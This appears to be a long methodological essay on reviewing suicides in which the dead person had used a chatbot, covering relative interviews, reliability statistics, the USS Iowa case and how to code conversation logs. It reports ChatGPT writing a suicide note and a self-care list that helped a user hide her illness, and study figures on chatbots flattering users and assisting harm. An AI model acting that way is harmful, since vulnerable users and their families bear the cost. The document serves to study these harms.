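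1. What was an ordinary week like for M. in the last few months? Did anything change?
2. What did M. usually do when something was on M.'s mind?
3. What did M. use the phone and the laptop for?
4. Did M. use any program that you can have a conversation with? Which one, and since when?
5. How do you know? Did M. tell you, did you see it, or did you find out afterwards?
6. What did M. say about it, if anything?
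7. What did M. seem to like or dislike about it?
8. Did M. use it more, less or about the same as time went on? What else was happening then?
9. Have you read any of the conversations, or followed news about cases like this?

The interviewer does not bring up the chatbot until the fourth question unless the informant mentions it, and should note who raised it first. The fifth question separates what a parent noticed at the time from what they learned after the death. The ninth question comes last because, asked earlier, it would influence the other answers. The interviewer should explain at the start that "I don't know" is a useful answer to any question.

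### Telling relatives what the log says

No published study seems to have examined how relatives react to learning what a dead person told a chatbot. In the nearest parallel, two of the parents whom Omerov and colleagues contacted were shocked to learn that officials had recorded their child's death as suicide. One wanted help reinvestigating the death and was later grateful for it. The other reacted badly, though her husband thought the contact had helped the family overall. Two cases are limited evidence, but they show that researchers can break such news by accident even in a carefully worded letter. A reviewer should therefore find out what a relative already knows before mentioning anything in the log.

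Relatives should learn what the conversation log contains after their own interview, so that it does not shape their account, but before they could hear about it from a reporter, a lawyer or each other. It helps if the interviewer has not read the log and so cannot reveal any of it.

Some relatives would rather not know what is in the chat log. Doctors already respect this kind of wish. Many people who have a parent with Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, choose not to be tested for it. But asking a father whether he wants to hear what his child wrote about him reveals that the child wrote something about him. Investigators can avoid this by asking every relative the same question at the consent stage, before anyone has read the log. Relatives could choose to hear everything relevant to the death, hear only a summary, name somebody to hear it for them, or hear nothing.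 They should be able to change their minds later.

An inquest is public, so the coroner cannot promise that the father will never learn what is in the conversations. If a passage about him is going to come up at the inquest, the father needs a warning even if he chose to hear nothing, though he could send a solicitor or a relative to read it for him.

When M.'s criticism of a relative bears on the death and the relative wants to hear it, the person who read the log should explain it face to face, with somebody the relative trusts in the room. The relative needs to know how often the criticism appears, over what period, and how the chatbot replied. A complaint M. typed once after an argument means something different from one M. repeated every week, and if M. wrote that the father never listened and the chatbot spent a page agreeing, that page is not M.'s opinion. The person explaining the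 log should mention any affectionate passages they found, but shouldn't search for them just to console the relative, and should never claim that M. didn't mean the rest, since nobody knows. Somebody should call a few days later, because people bereaved by suicide can become suicidal themselves.

### Relatives who are suing

Notredame and colleagues excluded some deaths for legal reasons. Their study still had several hundred suicides to work with, but a review of AI-involved deaths would lose many of its best-documented cases if it did the same. There is almost no evidence on how people experience these interviews during a lawsuit. One Canadian study in the review by Andriessen and colleagues lists a lawsuit against a mental health professional among the negative effects, without giving a number. In Dhaka, researchers contacted 358 families to complete 100 interviews. *Risk factors for suicide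 in Bangladesh* suggests fear of legal harassment as one possible reason for the low completion rate, though many families had moved or could not be traced.

That fear is reasonable in a suit against a chatbot company. OpenAI asked Adam Raine's parents for the eulogies from his memorial, so its lawyers would surely want a recording of a parent talking for three hours about a son's state of mind. If a mother says that she and her son had argued all week, she helps the review but may also help the defence. American researchers can obtain a federal certificate of confidentiality, which protects identifiable research records from subpoenas, but the company's lawyers can still ask her the same questions under oath. An English coroner's interview has no such protection, and OpenAI may receive the parent's statement if it has formal status at the inquest.

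The interviewer should explain this before the relative signs anything and suggest that she talk to her lawyer first. The lawyer may sit in but should not answer for her. The interviewer should ask what she saw and heard and leave the question of fault to the court. The notes should record whether she had already filed the suit or read the complaint. If she refuses the interview, the reviewer should count it as a refusal and draw no conclusions from it.

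### M.'s parents and friend

Suppose again that M. died on 1 March. The coroner sends both parents the same letter on the same day in early June and telephones each of them two weeks later. At the end of June, two interviewers who have not read the log each see one parent, on the same afternoon, in a place that parent has chosen. Neither interviewer repeats anything the other parent has said.

The mother had the laptop before the coroner took it, and may have read all five months of conversations. If so, much of what she says about M.'s chatbot use will come from the log, and the interviewer has to establish what she knew before reading it. The father may suspect that the interview is an attempt to change his mind about letting other people read the log. The interviewer should tell him that he can refuse the interview and still see the relevant passages, and that his objection stands whether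 or not he takes part. He may decide to take part because the interview lets him describe M. in his own words.

Both interviewers ask who M. was close to. If either parent names the friend, the coroner can write to the friend as someone who knew M. If neither does, the person reading the log gives the coroner the name privately. The letter does not mention the log, and the coroner does not tell the parents that the friend appears in it.

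The interviewer first tells the friend that M. left conversations with a chatbot, which may mention people M. knew. The friend then answers the same questions as the parents. The reader explains which confidences M. repeated only after the friend has answered, and then asks what would happen if M.'s parents recognised them. This may hurt, since the friend is grieving for someone who passed on a secret. In *The Reactions of Adolescents, Parents and Clinicians to Participating in Qualitative Research*, Andriessen, Krysinska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 17 young people who had given interviews about their own bereavement. Three reported moderate distress during the interview and none reported more, though one reported strong negative effects afterwards. But only two of the 20 young people in the original study had lost a friend, and nobody had told them anything new about the person who died.

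The friend should be warned before either parent sees a passage, and this meeting also serves as that warning. If the friend thinks the parents would still recognise a detail that is irrelevant to the death, the reader should agree during the meeting to leave it out.

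## How reliable a psychological autopsy is

Suppose M.'s parents and friend all say that M. had seemed depressed since the autumn. Two panels of experts reading the interview notes would probably both conclude that M. was depressed. The method would then be reliable, meaning that different assessors reach the same conclusion from the same material. Their shared conclusion might still not be valid, or true, because M. might have been hiding something else from all three people.

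Researchers can test reliability by adding a second assessor, but validity is harder to test because the only person who could confirm the diagnosis has died.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of reliability is the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, but it can flatter them. Psychological autopsies in rich countries usually find a mental disorder in about nine out of ten people who died by suicide. Two assessors who each diagnosed a disorder in 89% of cases at random, without reading any notes, would still agree about 80% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

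κ = (po − pe) ÷ (1 − pe)

Here po is the proportion of cases on which the assessors agree, and pe is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases and chance would produce 80%, the result is:

κ = (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.5

So the assessors achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". If only half the people had a disorder, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. Comparing kappas between groups is therefore risky when a disorder is common in one and rare in the other.

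In *Introducing the Psychological Autopsy Methodology Checklist*, Conner, Chapman and colleagues (2021) tested a 16-item checklist for judging the quality of studies that compare people who died by suicide with other people. Raters who independently applied it to 26 studies agreed 86.5% of the time, but kappa was 0.71.

In the Norwegian study of deaths under 16, a psychiatrist who did not know the interviewer's diagnoses made new ones for 14 randomly chosen interviews. Freuchen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82. This agreement is high, but 14 interviews are few, and both psychiatrists relied on the same parents' answers, so neither could have noticed if a parent had left something out.

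In *Rethinking the Role of Mental Illness in Suicide*, Phillips (2010) criticises a weaker check in a study from rural China, where interviewers scored three recordings of mock interviews. He argues that three recordings are too few, and that scoring someone else's interview does not show that a person can conduct one. He would prefer that trained clinicians separately interview the same informant. A reviewer may also need more than two raters. In their *Korea-Psychological Autopsy Manual*, Park, Seo and colleagues tested a standard set of 60 items on 37 cases and concluded that it was important to have at least four.

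### Relatives' answers compared with the person's own

Researchers can't check a psychological autopsy by interviewing the person who died, so they have tested the method's validity on living people. *Concordance of DSM-IV Axis I and II diagnoses* (Schneider, Maurer and colleagues, 2004) compared diagnoses of 35 people based on their own interviews with diagnoses based on interviews with a relative. In the DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual of the time, Axis I included conditions such as depression and alcohol dependence, and Axis II included personality disorders. Agreement between the two sets of diagnoses, measured by kappa, was above 0.79 for most Axis I disorders and above 0.65 for most personality disorders.

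The same researchers also checked reliability, using a second assessor for 33 people and a repeat interview for 29. Agreement (kappa) was above 0.84 for mood, anxiety and substance-related disorders. Chachamovich and colleagues, summarising the study, give only 0.65 for these checks, but in the original that figure applies to personality disorders. All the results are based on a small number of diagnoses, because few people in the sample had a disorder.

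*The validity of proxy-based data in suicide research* (Conner, 2001) came closer to the conditions of a real psychological autopsy. It compared diagnoses based on interviews with 80 patients, all aged 50 or over and in hospital after a suicide attempt, with diagnoses based on interviews with people who knew them. Agreement was substantial for major depression, bipolar disorder and substance dependence, moderate for anxiety disorders, and poor for substance abuse, which the diagnostic manual used in the study defined as harmful use short of dependence.

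Chachamovich and colleagues put the agreement in this research at 81 to 100%, but agreement rated "poor" can still produce percentages this high when a disorder is rare. If each source leads to a diagnosis in only 5% of patients, the two will match 90.5% of the time by chance. Both sets of diagnoses also drew on the patients' earlier medical records, which probably made them more similar. The parents of a 19-year-old may also know less about their child's state of mind than a wife knows about her husband's after 30 years of marriage.

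One study did involve people who had died. According to Chachamovich and colleagues, Kelly and Mann compared psychological autopsy diagnoses of 131 people with the diagnoses clinicians had made while they were alive. Agreement (kappa) was 0.84 for Axis I and 0.65 for Axis II. This is the best evidence that the method can recover a diagnosis, but the study covers only people whom a clinician had seen, so it cannot show how well the method works for people who never sought help. Some relatives may also have simply repeated what the doctor told them.

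The clinician can be wrong too, as Sophie Rottenberg's therapist was. *Clinical assessment versus research methods in the assessment of suicidal behavior* compared hospital records with researchers' detailed assessments of 50 depressed patients who had attempted suicide. At admission, clinicians had failed to record any history of suicidal behaviour for 12 of them. So when a psychological autopsy disagrees with the medical notes, the notes may be wrong.

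### What informants miss

A review of one death depends at least as much on life events as on diagnoses. In *How to integrate proxy data from two informants in life event assessment*, Zhang, Wang and Fang (2018) asked 416 living people in rural China, aged 15 to 34, about 64 kinds of recent event. They also asked two informants per person the same questions, usually a close relative and either a friend, a co-worker or a neighbour.

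| Kind of event | People who reported one | Relative also reported one | At least one informant also reported one | Informant reported one but the person did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 87 | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Family life | 118 | 74 | 86 | 59 |
| Work or study | 99 | 26 | 45 | 44 |
| Health | 113 | 55 | 70 | 50 |
| Legal and other | 50 | 7 | 11 | 32 |

The relatives missed about three quarters of the people who reported trouble or change at work or in their studies. Adding a friend's account helped, but the two informants together still missed more than half.

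Zhang and colleagues conclude that informants leave events out but seldom invent them. They base the claim that informants seldom invent events on high specificity, the share of people without an event for whom informants also reported none. But specificity can be high simply because most people had no such event. Of the 43 people whose informants reported a legal or other event, only 11 reported one themselves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the living subjects might have lied, so some of the other 32 may have hidden an event from the interviewer. Even so, a reviewer should not treat an informant's report of an event as certain.

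Zhang and colleagues recommend counting most kinds of event if either informant reports them, because the totals then come out about right. Informants reported a work or study event for 89 people, while 99 people reported one themselves. Only 45 people were in both groups, so the totals were close because missed events and apparently false ones roughly cancelled out. A researcher comparing totals across hundreds of people may be able to accept that, but a review of M.'s death covers one person, so errors can't cancel out across people.

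Informants can report some facts more reliably than others. Conner, Conwell and Duberstein (2001), in the second part of the hospital study, found evidence for using informants' reports of suicidal behaviour and of some stressful events and social support. Zhang and colleagues explain that agreement was substantial for public, observable events and lower for ambiguous ones. Feelings are even harder to report reliably. *The Mediating Role of Depressive Symptoms, Hopelessness, and Perceived Burden*, a study of older people in rural China, gives a correlation between people's own answers and their informants' of 0.59 for depressive symptoms and 0.68 for hopelessness, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

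Chatbot use is even harder for other people to observe. A father's statement that his child never confided in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence, and the interviewer should record it as "not known to the father" rather than "no".

### How the death changes the answers

In most of these tests the informants were not grieving, and none of the informants in the tests on living people knew that the person would die. A bereaved parent knows about the death and has usually spent months trying to understand it. *Life Events and Coping Strategies Among Young People Who Died by Suicide* calls this a "search after meaning", which can lead informants to pick out whatever might explain the death. For example, a mother may decide that it all began with a quarrel she would otherwise have forgotten within months.

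Almost any memory of a person can be made to fit a finding of suicide. Kaya, Erdem and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemology of death*, a review of psychological autopsy and artificial intelligence, note that someone's mood may seem to improve as the risk of suicide rises, perhaps because the person has made a decision. This may well be true of some people, but if both low and good spirits count as warnings, no account of someone's mood in the last week can count against suicide. An interviewer can guard against this by asking how often the same thing had happened before, since a cheerful weekend means little if M. had one every month.

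Other distortions make the dead person's troubles look smaller. Freuchen and colleagues warn that respondents may remember good qualities and forget bad ones, or deliberately withhold information. Suicide still carries stigma, and a family that fears blame has reason to leave out an earlier attempt or violence at home. Because grief can also lead respondents to exaggerate some things, a reviewer can't correct their accounts by adjusting every answer in the same direction.

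The families who take part may also differ from those who do not. Freuchen and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because their participation rate was 45% across suicides and accidents, while similar studies had come closer to 70%. A high participation rate can also mislead. Sanz-Gómez, Vera-Varela and colleagues (2025) report in *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex* that 72.8% of the families they contacted in Seville agreed to take part, but they could not reach many others, and their cases made up only a third of the suicides in the area.

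Comparison groups can also introduce bias. If researchers interview the relatives of people who died by suicide but question living people directly, they are comparing two kinds of evidence. Interviewing relatives for both groups is fairer, but the relatives of living people may be less forthcoming. The rural Chinese study that Phillips discusses identified mental disorders in only 3.8% of the living comparison group, while psychiatrists in a large survey had found them in 12.5% of people of about the same age. Either the interviewers probed less when nobody had died, or the relatives admitted less. Both would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

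Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tried to avoid this in their Seville study by using a comparison group of people who had died suddenly in other ways, mostly from natural causes, so that every informant was bereaved. They found an Axis I disorder in 87.2% of the suicides and 61.9% of the comparison group. *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* reports typical figures of 90% and 27% across the studies it reviews. The figures for suicides are close, so the gap is smaller in Seville mostly because of the choice of comparison group. People who die suddenly in middle age may have more mental disorders than their living neighbours, but grief may also make relatives report more symptoms after any death. The Seville figures cannot separate these explanations.

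Psychological autopsies have no universally accepted protocol, as Kaya and colleagues point out, so results depend partly on the investigator. The Seville team interviewed up to seven relatives for one death and settled discrepancies within the family group, while Zhang's informants answered separately. A family discussion may correct honest mistakes, but it may also let the most confident relative influence what the others remember.

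### The case against diagnosing the dead

Heidi Hjelmeland, a Norwegian suicide researcher, and her colleagues made the most fundamental criticism in 2012. They examined the questions interviewers use to assign a psychiatric diagnosis and argued that a relative or friend cannot reliably answer most of them. A diagnosis of depression may depend on whether someone felt worthless nearly every day for two weeks. A father can notice that his child has stopped eating, but he can only guess whether the child felt worthless. If the answers are guesses, two psychiatrists scoring them identically does not show that the diagnosis is correct.

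Hjelmeland and her colleagues concluded that psychological autopsies cannot support the familiar claim that 90% of people who die by suicide have a mental disorder. They wanted researchers to stop using the method for diagnosis and instead analyse narratives from many informants about each death.

Relatives may do better than this argument predicts. When Conner compared their answers with those of people who had just attempted suicide, the two agreed substantially on major depression, even after correcting for chance. A diagnosis doesn't need every answer to be right, and anyone in the same house can see several symptoms of depression, such as lost sleep or weight. But part of the agreement may have come from the shared medical records.

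The Chinese studies give the method some further support. Phillips cites a national study of 895 suicides that found a mental disorder in 63%, and the rural study of 392 young people, which found one in 48%. If interviewers produced a diagnosis whenever somebody had died by suicide, the figure should be near 90% everywhere. Phillips thinks the lower rates are reasonably accurate, partly because two independent studies got similar results for young adults. But he also notes that few mentally ill people in China receive treatment, so researchers there have fewer clinical records to fill gaps in relatives' accounts. This might explain some of the difference between countries.

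Other researchers preferred to improve the method, and had begun doing so before Hjelmeland's criticism appeared. Conner's *The next generation of psychological autopsy studies. Part 1. Interview content* recommends ways to get better information about mental disorders and life events, and discusses neglected subjects such as personality traits. Phillips wanted interviewers to measure how severe symptoms were, not only record whether a disorder was present. He also wanted them to assess how much each life event affected the person, since counting events treats losing a job and losing a friend as equal. Finally, he wanted in-depth interviews alongside the standard questions, which is close to what Hjelmeland later recommended.

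These reforms would make the answers more informative, but a father still couldn't report thoughts his child never expressed. Narratives have the same limit, and they leave even more room for hindsight than fixed questions do. Hjelmeland's argument is strongest for conditions that consist mainly of private thoughts, and for young people who hid things from their families. It goes too far if it rules out every diagnosis, including one for a person whose wife witnessed three episodes of severe depression.

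A review of a single death can avoid most of the dispute, because a coroner does not need a psychiatric diagnosis to establish how M. died. Unless a doctor diagnosed M. before M. died, the report can state what each informant saw and when, without adding a diagnosis. "The friend noticed from December that M. had stopped answering messages" is more useful than "M. had major depression", and anyone who remembers events differently can challenge it.

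### The USS Iowa

Officials have sometimes treated a psychological reconstruction as proof of what happened. On 19 April 1989, an explosion in a gun turret killed 47 sailors on the American battleship USS Iowa. The Navy decided that one of them, Clayton Hartwig, a 24-year-old gunner's mate, had probably caused the explosion in order to kill himself. Poythress, Otto and colleagues write in *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident* that the main support for this conclusion was an "equivocal death analysis" by the FBI, a method related to the psychological autopsy. The FBI agents worked from material that Navy investigators had gathered and did not interview Hartwig's family and friends themselves.

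The Navy alleged that Hartwig was suicidal and upset about a soured relationship, and it made claims about his sexuality, according to Time. His family protested, and Congress held hearings. The American Psychological Association organised 12 psychologists to review the FBI's work for the House Armed Services Committee. Of the 14 experts the committee consulted in all, 11 criticised the conclusions. Although the experts read the same file, they differed considerably about what had been in Hartwig's mind and could agree only on broad categories.

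In March 1990 a House panel concluded that the Navy had failed to prove its case (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Doubts Navy Probe of Iowa Blast*, 1990). The Navy's investigating officer had told a Senate hearing that his report contained his opinions, and that such an investigation was meant "to discover and learn", not to convict (U.S. Naval Institute). That may be a fair account of the rules, but it was little comfort to a family whose son the Navy had publicly blamed for 46 other deaths.

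Physical evidence changed the Navy's position. Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, reexamined the explosion, and GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991) published their final technical report. Time reports that new laboratory analysis showed the explosion could have been an accident. The Navy reopened the case and apologised to Hartwig's family in October 1991, but it never established the cause.

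The FBI's analysis could at most have shown that Hartwig was the sort of man who might have done it. Investigators could read too much into a chat log in the same way. Someone who writes about death every night may still die in an accident, and a coroner who opens the log first may stop looking for evidence of an accident. Physical evidence should come first when the coroner decides how a person died. Poythress and colleagues argue for limits on such analyses, and one sensible limit would be never to name a dead person as a killer on psychological evidence alone.

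### What a log repairs

A conversation log fixes two weaknesses of the interviews better than changing the questions could. The first is informants' memory. Kaya and colleagues note that informants recall the time just before the death more clearly than earlier changes, whereas digital records are continuous and dated. In the invented case, M.'s mother might say everything changed after an exam in January. If M. had already told the chatbot in November about weeks without sleep, the exam cannot have started the sleeplessness, though it may have made it worse.

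The other is secrecy. The relatives in Zhang's study missed most trouble at work or school, which people may well mention to a chatbot. A log can also contain the private thoughts that Hjelmeland says relatives can only guess at. If M. wrote every day for two weeks about feeling worthless, the reviewer no longer has to ask the father whether M. felt that way, but must still consider whether M. was joking, exaggerating or writing fiction.

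Having a conversation log doesn't remove hindsight bias, because the person reading it knows how it ended. "I'm so tired of all this" looks like a warning when the reader knows the student died, but would otherwise look like an ordinary complaint. Reviewers could measure this effect by mixing de-identified passages from M. with passages from living volunteers of the same age, then asking a reader who doesn't know which is which to rate them. The Nunavut team did something similar when it hid the outcome from the experts checking its diagnoses. Such a test would need volunteers willing to share their own conversations, and it would be more practical for a national inquiry than for one coroner.

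Chat logs also don't correct selection bias, and may make it worse, because they exist only for people who used a chatbot and kept the conversations. Adding logs to interviews could therefore give a detailed picture of an even less typical group.

Kaya and colleagues warn that the software used to analyse digital evidence becomes a source of uncertainty itself. Their review has no data of its own and discusses social media, messages and search histories rather than chatbots, but the warning also applies to chatbot logs. A program that scores messages for signs of depression depends on the writing it was trained on, and it may misread slang, irony or a second language. It may also make a correlation between certain words and suicide look like an explanation of one death. A human reader avoids some of these errors, but no published study seems to have measured how well two readers of the same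 dead person's chatbot log agree.

Logs could allow a more direct test of the interviews. If informants answer before they see the log, as they should anyway, researchers can compare their answers with what the person wrote at the time. Across a few hundred deaths, this would show which questions bereaved relatives answer well and which they cannot answer. The log would be an imperfect standard, since people keep things from chatbots too, but the comparison would involve people who had died and relatives who were grieving, which the studies of living people could not.

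For M., reliability conflicts with privacy. A careful researcher would want at least two people to read all five months of conversations independently, and the Korean results suggest that even two may be too few. But M.'s father wants as few readers as possible, and the conversations also contain the friend's secrets. One compromise is that the appointed reader reads everything and a second person reads four randomly chosen weeks. Each would independently note which days contain anything relevant to the death. Comparing their notes for those 28 days would be enough to reveal serious disagreement, but not to calculate a precise kappa. If the readers disagree badly, the coroner should tell both parents, then decide whether the uncertainty justifies letting the second reader see the rest.

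## Reading the conversation logs

The coroner can compare two readers' notes on M.'s log only if both looked for the same things in the same text. The readers have to agree beforehand on what counts as the log, what to look for and how much to read. Sophie Rottenberg's log is among the best described outside a lawsuit, and an independent psychologist has read it.

### The Rottenberg log

After Rottenberg died in February 2025, her mother, Laura Reiley, searched her texts, voicemails and journals for an explanation. Reiley told Hepburn, in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log*, that she had not thought to check ChatGPT. That July, Rottenberg's best friend found the log, which included about five months of conversations with Harry, a therapist Rottenberg had asked ChatGPT to play. Rottenberg had told Harry about her suicidal thoughts.

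In The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), Reiley writes that Harry "said many of the right things". It recommended professional help and suggested a list of emergency contacts, and Michigan Public reports that it gave the number of the national crisis line. But it also answered questions about psychiatric drugs as if it were a qualified clinician. It refused at first to write a suicide note, but later wrote the one Reiley's daughter left for her parents. According to The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), she gave it her own thoughts and asked it to reword them to hurt her family less. Her parents hated the note because it did not sound like her.

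NPR, the American public radio network, showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity. In *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, Chatterjee (2026) reports Whiteside's view that the chatbot responded to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside said a therapist who knew about the suicidal thoughts would have discussed them first, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. She also saw shame in the log, which the chatbot neither recognised nor questioned, and it never explored why Rottenberg would not tell her therapist. A search for dangerous replies would have missed all this, because Whiteside was describing questions the chatbot did not ask. However, she was only one reader, and she knew how the log ended.

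OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that it had since strengthened ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts. Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused the death, but she thinks it made it easier for her daughter to hide how ill she was. She has campaigned for regulation instead of suing. Not suing let the family choose which passages to publish and which outsiders could read the rest, but it also meant that they had no court to order OpenAI to produce the system record. As a result, the public knows a good deal about what Harry wrote but almost nothing about whether OpenAI's software detected the danger.

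### Checking that the log is complete

The reader should work from a full export, not screenshots or passages a relative has copied. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* explains that an export contains the account's chat history and a viewer for searching it. The export can take seven days to arrive, and the usual download link expires after 24 hours. M.'s estate should request the export because the reader has no authority over the account.

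The reader then compares the export with the sealed copy of the laptop. A conversation that appears in only one of them needs an explanation. It may be archived or belong to another account, two possibilities OpenAI tells users to check when chats are missing. If M. used the ChatGPT program for Windows, the laptop may hold more records. *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* (2025) describes how to recover chat logs and other traces the program leaves behind. Deleted conversations will be missing from the export, so the reader should list any gaps and not assume that M. had no conversations during them.

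Someone may also have altered the text. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, note that people can easily forge screenshots and edit exported text without leaving a trace. They built a prototype that mathematically links each exchange to the one before it and has both the user and the company sign the result, so that later changes would show. Existing chatbots offer nothing like this, so the best check for now is to compare copies from different sources, ideally including the company's. The specialist who seals the laptop copy should also record its hash, a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters even one letter.

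Even a complete log may not have one fixed order, because a conversation splits into branches when a user edits an earlier message or asks for a different answer. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT exports keep these branches, and they chose one path through each conversation for their analysis. That makes sense for counting hundreds of thousands of messages, but a death reviewer should read every branch. The original version of an edited message may preserve wording the person decided to change, and the person may well have read an answer before asking for a different one.

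### Building a timeline

The Times reports that none of Rottenberg's messages had dates. Her mother could see her getting worse but could not easily match a conversation to a particular day. The format of the copy may matter, because Moore and colleagues could extract times and model versions from ChatGPT's official data files but found no message times in PDFs.

For M., the reader would put each day's use on the same timeline as the exams, medical appointments and quarrels that informants described. The reader also needs to mark gaps between messages and convert times to local time, or a message typed late in the evening may appear under the next day's date. Hepburn noticed that when a user returns to a conversation after two weeks, the chatbot may reply as if it were still the same day. Without a marked gap, the two halves look like one continuous exchange.

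The timeline should begin with M.'s first use of the chatbot, not the first alarming message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, argues that risk builds over time and rarely appears at a tipping point. But a reader who expects a decline will probably find one, so the timeline should also include the good weeks.

### What researchers have coded

Coding means marking each message with labels, or codes, from a fixed list called a codebook. Moore and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, developed the most detailed codebook for harmful chatbot conversations. They collected logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, one of whom died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers started with 53 codes and reduced them to 28, with 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for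 the user's. Each code has a definition and examples of what counts and what does not.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they flattered or affirmed the user. This broad category includes restating what someone has said, as a good counsellor might. On average, 15.5% of a user's messages showed delusional thinking. The team excluded logs without signs of delusion, so these rates do not apply to ordinary users.

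For a death review, the most useful part is what the chatbots did soon after a disclosure. The published version by Moore and colleagues gives these rates:

| After the user expressed | Chatbot acknowledged the feelings | Chatbot discouraged harm | Chatbot encouraged or assisted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | 66.2% | 56.4% | 9.9% |
| Violent thoughts (82 messages) | 59.6% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

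These figures are less reliable than they look because only three people sent five or more of the suicidal messages and only two sent five or more of the violent ones, so the rates mostly describe a few conversations. An AI model also coded the messages and replies. Two researchers checked every user message that it had marked as suicidal or violent, but only a sample of the chatbot's replies. In that sample, most of the human readers agreed with the model on just three of the ten replies it had marked as assisting violence, and on three of ten for self-harm. The model may have done better on replies that directly followed a disclosure, but the figures in the last column could well be too high.

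The second collection consists of people's accounts rather than conversations. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, gathered them through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, friends or others. Clinicians coded delusions as present in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four accounts described a death by suicide.

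These people chose to report harm to a group that exists because of such harm, so the percentages do not measure how often chatbots harm people. The researchers treat them as an early warning, not as evidence of cause. The two studies are not fully independent, because the Human Line Project also supplied some of the Stanford team's logs. The project's chief executive co-wrote the second study, and two other authors have received OpenAI funding for unrelated research.

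### A codebook for deaths

A death review could use Stanford's method of coding messages, which includes checking what the chatbot wrote next. The Human Line study has a better method for questions about the whole case. Pairs of clinicians rated each item as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and a third clinician settled disagreements. The last two ratings are easy to confuse. If M. never mentioned seeing a doctor, the rating is "not mentioned", and the reader should check the medical records.

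Neither scheme would have captured most of what Whiteside saw. The Stanford codes include isolation but not shame or hiding distress from a therapist, and they do not record whether the chatbot asked about risk. A codebook for suicides could combine adapted Stanford codes with some new ones:

| Whose message | Code | What counts | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Suicidal thoughts | A present wish or plan to die | Song lyrics, fiction, another person's thoughts |
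| User | Shame or burden | Feeling worthless, or a burden to others | Ordinary annoyance at a mistake |
| User | Concealment | Hiding distress from a named or described person | Simply not mentioning anyone |
| User | Offline contact | Having talked to somebody or sought help | Intending to |
| Chatbot | Asks about risk | A direct question about intent or safety | "How are you feeling today?" |
| Chatbot | Points to people | Urging contact with a person or a crisis service | General advice on coping |
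| Chatbot | Supports secrecy | Agreeing that nobody should know | Accepting a refusal but asking again later |
| Chatbot | Endorses a harsh belief | Treating "they'd be better off without me" as true | Saying that the thought sounds painful |
| Chatbot | Encourages or assists harm | Approval or practical help | Discussing the subject without either |

One message can have several codes. If M. writes that nobody at home must find out about the sleepless nights, and the chatbot replies that this is understandable but suggests telling a doctor, M.'s message counts as concealment. The reply counts as pointing to people, not as supporting secrecy.

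The readers should practise on invented conversations and then finalise the codebook before opening M.'s log. Otherwise they may add a code because one passage upset them. Concrete codes work best. In the Stanford team's tests, human readers agreed well about suicidal thoughts (a kappa of 0.86) but poorly about whether the chatbot had given something "grand significance" (0.17), though each test used only 20 messages. The Human Line raters had similar trouble deciding whether a chatbot had encouraged harm (0.44). The readers should therefore note the words on which they based each code, so that the coroner can settle a disagreement by looking at one passage.

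### Comparing the codes with the system record

The readers should finish coding before they see the company's safety flags, because the flags would influence which messages they find alarming. The coroner can then compare the readers' codes with the flags. If both readers coded a message as suicidal and the company reports no flag, either the software missed the message or the flag no longer exists, and the company should say which. A flag that neither reader can explain may be a false alarm or refer to a conversation missing from the export.

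If a conversation was flagged, investigators can ask whether a person saw the flag. Michigan Public reports that trained staff review a conversation before OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature sends an alert. The record should show when someone reviewed the conversation and what they decided.

Knowing the model version and what else the model had received helps explain its replies, and may make bizarre ones easier to understand. Moore and colleagues note that ChatGPT exports can contain hidden messages, such as system instructions, that the user never saw but that may have influenced the answer. Something M. had written months earlier could also have affected a reply through the system's memory. Temporary chats are an exception, since OpenAI says they do not create or update memories.

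### How a log can mislead

People sometimes type things they do not mean. For her podcast, Hepburn used suicidal language with four chatbots to see how they would respond, and anyone who read only those logs might think she was in danger. She also found that ChatGPT's voice mode gave no crisis resources until she asked for them, while the text version consistently provided them. Whoever reads M.'s logs therefore needs to know which conversations M. had by voice.

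Role-play is harder to judge. Moore and colleagues had to revise their instructions repeatedly before the AI coder could distinguish it reasonably well from sincere statements. Fiction can still be relevant. One participant began by writing stories with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. The reader should mark role-play passages "fiction or uncertain", then check whether M. referred to the story elsewhere as though it were real. A simple count of words about suicide, like those in the Raine lawsuit, cannot separate role-play from sincere statements.

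Drafts written by a chatbot can also mislead people who haven't seen the log. After a crisis in December, Rottenberg's parents asked her to list what she would do for herself each day. She came back with a thoughtful list, which encouraged them. ChatGPT had written it, but this was clear only from the log.

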